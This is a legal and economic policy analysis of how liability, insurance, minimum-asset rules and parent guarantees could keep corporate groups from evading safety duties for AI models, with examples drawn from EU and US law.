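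Companies that share control of a model share the duties that come with it. Before release, they must choose a lead company from among themselves that is able to perform those duties, and the others must help it. After release, each must share what the others need to prevent or stop harm. They may agree on who bears the cost, but no agreement limits the claims of a regulator or an injured person.

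Data-protection law requires joint controllers to set out their responsibilities in a transparent arrangement. Joint control does not imply equal responsibility, as the barristers' chambers 5RB points out. Whatever the arrangement says, the people whose data the companies use may exercise their rights against any of the controllers. In the running example, the parent could likewise make the model company promise to reimburse it for every fine, but the promise would be worth at most €50 million and the regulator could ignore it.

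The shared duty could help victims too. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act protects individuals as well as the public, so people in countries such as Germany and the Netherlands could sue a company that harmed them by breaching it. If courts agree, giving the parent the provider's duties would give victims a claim against the parent. If the original model and a later modification both contributed to the harm, Hacker and Holweg would let victims claim the full amount from either company.

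The EU's revised rules on defective products, which member states must adopt by December 2026, already use control in a similar way. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes its manufacturer. A parent that told its model company to retrain the model could hardly argue that the retraining was outside its control. The rules cover death, injury, and damage to consumers' property and data, but not harms such as discrimination.

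### The four moves under the rule

| Move | What happens now | What would happen under the rule | What gap remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a subsidiary | The subsidiary probably qualifies as EU provider, and the parent may avoid the role | The parent owes the duties too, and the regulator can fine it on group turnover | A foreign parent may withhold its records or refuse to pay |
| Passing the role downstream | A customer can become the provider of a high-risk system and release the original one | The customer answers for the risks it adds, and the developer for what only it can do | A small customer may be unable to compensate victims |
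| Splitting the work | Affiliates in California may each stay below the computing threshold | The law adds their computing together and treats the group as one | Unrelated companies may divide the work without sharing an owner |
| Selling to a weak buyer | A share sale moves the role without any check on the buyer | The seller stays bound until the buyer passes the check, and for any power it keeps | A buyer that passes may run out of money later |

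A group could still escape the duties by actually giving up control. If the parent moved its engineers, computers and weights into a subsidiary and sold that subsidiary to a capable buyer, the rule would rightly release the parent. Few groups would give up that much to avoid a fine. Without a sale, the parent would remain in control because it could still replace the subsidiary's directors, however independent the subsidiary looked.

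### Investors, cloud hosts and licensors

A loose test of control would cover many companies that have some power over a model but no say in its safety. A minority investor may be able to veto a merger. A cloud host stores the weights and can cut off a customer that doesn't pay. A patent owner can end a licence. If all of them owed a provider's duties, some would stop dealing with AI developers and others would demand a say in decisions they don't understand.

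Meyers and colleagues report that Microsoft's catalogue offered business customers more than 1,700 models and Google's more than 130. A platform that mainly distributes other companies' models could not perform many of a model provider's duties, and they think its role should depend on how far it supervises or selects the models. The argument is sound, even though it may benefit Amazon and Microsoft, which both run such platforms and were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input.

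The control test already limits each company to duties that its powers let it perform. A further sentence could exclude the ordinary cases:

> A power does not count if a company holds it only to protect an investment, to enforce ordinary licence terms or to run a general service on a customer's instructions.

Without the word "only", sellers would describe their remaining powers as investor protection. An investor that can block new share issues is protecting its money, but one that must approve every release, and uses its approval to bring the date forward, is helping to run the model. A host that chooses the safety filters for one developer is also doing more than renting out computers. Courts would have to decide some difficult cases in between, as they do in data-protection law.

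### Developers that publish their weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy and change them, and the developer cannot take them back. According to Teichmann, the AI Act sets lighter duties for open models because it makes little sense to require a developer to supervise uses it no longer controls. He also warns that an exception that is too broad could leave powerful models unregulated, while one that is too narrow could discourage useful open development.

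But the developer controlled the model until it published the weights. If losing control ended every duty, publication would be the easiest way to shed them all. The rule should therefore apply each duty for as long as the developer has the power to perform it. The developer would have to test the model before release and answer for a careless decision to publish. After release, it would have to do only what it still can, such as warning users about a fault and publishing a corrected version. Anyone who removes the safety training from a copy would answer for that change, although regulators may never find out who did it.

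### Uncertainty for ordinary acquisitions

A company that wants to buy an AI business needs to know when the seller's duties end and its own begin. If the regulator takes a year to approve a transfer, some useful deals will fail. Start-ups could also find it harder to raise money, because investors expect to sell their shares one day.

A time limit on the regulator's decision would help. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission must normally decide within 45 working days of receiving complete information whether a platform company meets the thresholds, and an AI regulator could have the same limit. The regulator could also publish a list of the companies responsible for each advanced model, as the Commission does for the platforms it regulates, so that buyers could see who is responsible. The check should apply only to transfers of control over advanced models, so a pension fund that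 bought 2 percent of a listed developer would not have to go through it.

The hardest case is a developer that is running out of money, because it may need to sell within days and its engineers may leave before the regulator finishes reading the documents. Keeping the seller bound by the duty achieves little if it is about to cease to exist. The regulator could let a buyer take over the servers at once, on condition that the buyer restricts risky uses until the check is complete. If no capable buyer comes forward, the regulator would need the power to order the model switched off and its weights stored securely, and someone would have to pay for this.

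## Rules that put enough money behind the duty

The party in control of a model may owe every safety duty but be unable to pay for the safety work or for the harm the model causes. Legislators can prevent this with a financial responsibility rule, which requires a company to have minimum assets, insurance, a bond or a parent guarantee before it begins a risky activity. They can also let victims collect from another company in the supply chain.

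### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

A minimum asset rule could bar the model company from releasing its model until it holds €375 million, the amount at which the €3 million of tests pays for itself. In Shavell's 2005 model, where people cannot change how much they own, such a rule works only by keeping the poorest out of the activity. But a corporate group can respond by moving another €325 million into its subsidiary. The parent then has more to lose, and so a reason to run the tests, provided that it cannot take the money back soon afterwards.

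The minimum assets a company must hold should normally be lower than the possible harm, because a very high minimum also excludes companies whose work is worth more than the harm it causes. Compulsory insurance can exclude fewer of them. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident costs 100 and has a 10 percent chance of happening however careful people are, so the activity is worthwhile only for those who gain more than 10. To deter people who would gain only 5, the state must require assets of 50, which also excludes anyone who would gain 15 but owns only 20. If the state instead requires insurance for the full 100, the premium of 10 deters those who would gain 5 but not those who would gain 15, and anyone who can afford it may take part.

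In the running example, the model company would need about €325 million of cover on top of its own €50 million. An insurer that could check whether the company had run the tests would charge a fair premium of €3.25 million without them and €0.65 million with them. The tests would therefore save the company €2.6 million in premiums and €0.4 million in expected losses to its own assets, which together just cover the cost of testing.

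If an insurer cannot check how careful a company is, it must charge the same premium regardless, so the company cannot earn a discount by being careful. The company also has slightly less to lose in an accident, because it has spent some of its assets on the premium. Compulsory insurance would then make the company a little less careful than it would be without insurance.

| Rule for the model company | Saving from €3 million of tests | Worth running? |
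|---|---|---|
| None | €0.4 million | No |
| Parent adds €325 million in assets | €3 million | Just |
| €325 million of cover, insurer checks for tests | About €3 million | Just |
| €325 million of cover, insurer cannot check | €0.37 million | No |
| Parent guarantees all the harm | €8 million | Yes |

Shavell thinks these rules tend to do more harm than good when a company can hurt only its customers, who can pay less for a risky product or refuse to buy it. The case for the rules is much stronger when a model could hurt strangers.

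Shavell's model also assumes that care makes accidents less likely. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assume instead that care makes them less harmful, and find that banning judgment-proof parties can be best. An AI provider can do both, by testing a model to prevent some accidents and withdrawing it quickly to limit the damage from others. A model company that cannot withdraw its own model is a good candidate for such a ban.

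### A guarantee from the parent

A parent guarantee is a parent company's promise to pay whatever its subsidiary cannot. It suits the running example better than insurance because the parent already knows whether its engineers ran the tests. Shavell adds that if a related company can't observe how much care was taken, making it liable for only part of the harm may work better.

The guarantee is worth only as much as the parent can pay. Shavell cites research warning that companies liable for others may reduce their own capital to limit what they can lose. A regulator should therefore check the guarantor's accounts every year. It should also have to approve any change to the guarantee, since Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary LTL halved their funding agreement on their own. If the parent sells the model company, the guarantee should continue until the buyer provides an equally good one.

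### The EU's new product liability rules

Legislators can also give victims more companies to sue. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It counts software as a product, and its preamble treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

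The Directive defines manufacturer more broadly than the AI Act defines provider. A company qualifies if it develops a product, has one made, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name or trademark on the product. In the running example, the parent qualifies because it develops the model, and the model company qualifies because the model carries its name. When several companies are liable for the same harm, victims can claim the full amount from any of them.

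The parent can still avoid liability if it proves that it neither placed the model on the market nor put it into service. As under the AI Act, it is unsettled whether handing a model to a subsidiary counts as supplying the market, but here the parent has the burden of proof. If the model company builds the model into its own app, victims can also sue the parent as the maker of a defective component.

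When the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also claim from its importer or authorised representative. If they cannot identify any liable company in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month. These rules give victims someone to sue in the EU, but not necessarily someone with enough money to compensate them. For example, an Irish office with €50 million would satisfy the rules.

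If the manufacturer is insolvent, the distributor does not have to pay in its place. The European Union merely allows member states to use or create compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money. The Directive does not require manufacturers to hold insurance or minimum assets. It compensates only individuals, so a hospital could not claim under it for equipment that a model destroyed.

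The Directive does give safety duties some extra force by requiring courts to presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A provider that skipped a test required by the AI Act would therefore find it harder to defend itself against victims' claims.

*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government still had not put a bill before parliament with five days left before the 9 December deadline for writing the Directive into national law. The EU has no separate law on AI liability, because the European Commission withdrew its proposal for one. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and a member of the European Parliament discuss the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports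 that lawmakers are split over whether to bring such rules back.

### Sellers that pay for an insolvent manufacturer

Some American states deal with insolvency more directly by making the seller of a defective product liable when its manufacturer cannot pay. Such a rule would help if a corporate group named a poor subsidiary as the manufacturer and sold the model through a rich affiliate or a large cloud platform. The platform would also have a reason to demand proof of insurance before it offered anyone's model.

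In the running example, however, the seller is the company with little money, so a rule that moves liability from the manufacturer to the seller would move it away from the parent. An AI version of the rule would have to let victims claim against the developer as well as the seller. It would also need to spare small shops and app makers, which have even less money than an insolvent model company and know less about the model.

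### Insurers as safety inspectors

Some scholars want insurers to supervise AI developers as well as pay claims. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) objects to American proposals under which developers would choose and pay licensed private organisations to check their safety. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to do this, and Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations. Weil compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they graded.

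An insurer that covers an unsafe developer has to pay when something goes wrong. It could hire the same specialists an auditor would, but they would work for a company that loses money if they are wrong. Weil acknowledges this works only for harms an insurer can afford. In an extreme catastrophe, the insurer would also be judgment-proof, so it would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the most extreme risks.

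Daniel Schwarcz (not the Schwarcz who wrote about judgment-proofing) and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will make AI much safer. Their argument, which Trout reports and answers, draws on insurance against cyberattacks. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to find it very hard to price the risk of a particular AI developer and to rely on facts that are easy to verify, such as the size of its operations and the industries that use its products. Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm, by helping their clients defend lawsuits.

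This is a serious problem for the running example, because a premium based on the model company's size would be the same with or without the tests. Trout replies that even crude premiums would discourage developers from releasing models too widely. He adds that insurers can refuse to cover a company that lacks particular safeguards, as cyber insurers do when they require multi-factor authentication (a second check at login). That is a good answer for known precautions, because an insurer can demand the €3 million of tests without knowing exactly how much they reduce the risk. It is less convincing for dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for.

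Trout proposes requiring the few developers of the most advanced models to carry roughly $2 billion or more of insurance for specified catastrophes. The policy could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. He would bar captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because the largest groups would otherwise insure themselves. A captive could also recreate the problem of the model company, since it is another subsidiary whose money the group controls, although insurance regulators require it to stay solvent.

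Weil and Trout disagree about whether insurers should compete. Weil expects competing insurers to price risk accurately, because an insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses clients if it charges too much. Trout would prefer a single insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. He argues that competing insurers spend too little on safety research, because rivals can copy the results, and may charge too little at first to win customers. But he also sees a danger in a single insurer where liability depends on negligence. Courts often judge negligence by the industry's usual practice, so an insurer that covered every developer could limit its payouts by keeping that practice lax.

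They also disagree about how much judgment-proofness matters. Weil relies on the fact that the largest possible harms exceed what AI companies are worth. Trout treated lack of money as central in his earlier work but now puts more weight on the race for market share and founders' overconfidence. He doubts that the heads of leading AI companies would behave very differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If he is right, a financial responsibility rule would improve safety mainly through the insurer's inspections and conditions. A parent guarantee, which involves no outside inspector, would then do less for safety than the table suggests.

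### The price and the limits of cover

Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge about 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit for up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. He thinks the market would probably fail beyond about $500 million unless the government intervened. At 6 to 10 percent, €325 million of cover would cost the model company between €19.5 million and €32.5 million, which is about equal to its annual turnover or more.

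The parent could easily pay that, but an independent start-up with the same model might not be able to. Suppose the start-up's model would earn €15 million and cost society €5 million. Releasing it would be worthwhile, but the start-up could not afford the premium. Weil argues that the system is working as it should when a developer cannot pay its premium. That is true if the premium is fair, but much of this one reflects the insurer's uncertainty. Applying the rule only to the most advanced models would protect most small companies, and Trout suggests that the required cover could rise with a developer's activity.

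The most that insurers could provide is far below the worst possible losses. Trout puts the limit for a single company at about $20 billion. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is 800 times as much. Governments can add their own coverage. In the United States, for example, a federal programme shares terrorism losses with insurers, up to $100 billion a year.

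Modest cover can still make a company run its tests, because the €375 million threshold does not rise with the size of the accident. But modest cover does not stop harmful releases. If a tested model has a 0.2 percent chance of causing €20 billion in harm, its expected cost to society is €43 million, including the tests. A company with only €375 million at stake faces an expected cost of €3.75 million, also including the tests, so it would release the model if it were worth €10 million.

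### Making other developers pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, all the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Developers would then have a reason to watch their rivals and share safety tools. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable in the first place.

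Friedman suggests that rival developers should normally pay only after the responsible company has used up its own money, so that companies don't take more risks at their rivals' expense. This safeguard fails if the responsible company has little money. In the running example, the model company would pay €50 million, and rival developers would owe the other €950 million before the parent had paid anything. The scheme should therefore use up the whole group's money before rivals have to pay. It should also combine the group's computing power and revenue when setting contributions, or a group could lower its share by dividing them among affiliates.

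The rivals would at least have a strong reason to object to an empty subsidiary before an accident happened. They understand the industry and could tell the regulator which company really trains the model. They might also exaggerate a competitor's faults, so the regulator would have to check their reports.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a different model, taken from nuclear power, where the law directs claims after an accident to the plant's operator. He would make the developer of a frontier model strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophes, up to a cap, so victims would not have to prove carelessness and nobody else would be liable. Exclusive liability reduces litigation and lets insurers concentrate their money on one policyholder. Trout would set the cap well above what developers could pay and require them to buy insurance.

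Exclusive liability could be disastrous for victims if the only liable company has few assets. Suppose the law treated the model company as the developer and required it to carry €325 million of insurance. After a €1 billion accident, victims would receive at most €375 million. They would also lose their direct claim against the parent for careless training, which could bring them the full €1 billion. Legislators who want exclusive liability should therefore place it on every company in the group that controls the model, and release only outsiders such as customers and cloud hosts.

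### Companies run by AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, may soon run companies. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate, so a court could trace the action to the company and its human owners.

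Arbel and colleagues expect liability to influence the agents directly. Agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so those running an A-corp should avoid harm that would make it lose either. The judgment-proof problem weakens this incentive, because an A-corp with €20,000 in assets that causes €2 million in damage can lose only 1 percent of that amount. Its owners could face claims if they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but an owner who left the agents to work alone may have had no opportunity to do so.

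A-corps would therefore need capital rules. The law could link the required assets or insurance to what the certificate allows, requiring much more for operating laboratory equipment than for booking travel. The certificate could become invalid as soon as the A-corp no longer met this requirement, which would be easier to enforce than a fine. The law should also count all of one owner's A-corps together. Otherwise an owner could put each of a thousand agents into its own small company, much as William Carlton split his taxis among small companies. The developer that trained the underlying model should keep its own duties, or it could use A-corps as a new kind of empty subsidiary.

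These rules would not suit every form of legal status for AI. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish the personhood of companies, which the law creates, from the legal identity of human beings, which the law recognises and which brings basic rights. A state can refuse to register a company that lacks capital, but it could hardly make money a condition for recognising a person. An AI system with this kind of legal identity might therefore owe damages it could not pay.

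### Paying for the safety work

Compensation alone does not repair a dangerous model. An insurer can pay victims €1 billion without having the weights, training records or engineers needed to correct the fault. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to deliver money. Shavell cites a 2002 study which found that victims received only 42 percent of what defendants paid in the American liability system, with much of the rest going to lawyers. He concludes that the best justification for these rules may be the care they encourage.

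A bond, like those in Boomhower's Texas study, can pay for the work itself. The company deposits money, or a bank or insurer promises it, and the regulator can draw on it if the company doesn't do the work. An AI regulator could use a bond to keep a failed developer's servers running in a restricted mode, store the weights securely and warn customers. The regulator would still need a legal right to the weights and records, because money won't help if the parent company refuses to hand them over.

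A clause could combine money with performance:

Before releasing a model, the companies that control it must show that they have enough assets, insurance or guarantees to pay for the harm it could cause, up to an amount set by the regulator. Loans between companies in the same group do not count, nor does cover from an insurer the group owns. A company able to test, correct and withdraw the model must guarantee that this work will be done, and a bond must cover the cost if that company fails.

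The amounts would be hard to set. The €375 million figure depends on how much the tests reduce the risk of an accident, which nobody knows for a real frontier model. The regulator could base the bond on costs it can estimate, such as a year's pay for the safety team and a year's rent for the servers. It could initially require the largest amount of insurance that independent insurers will sell at an affordable price, then raise the requirement as insurers learn more about the risk.
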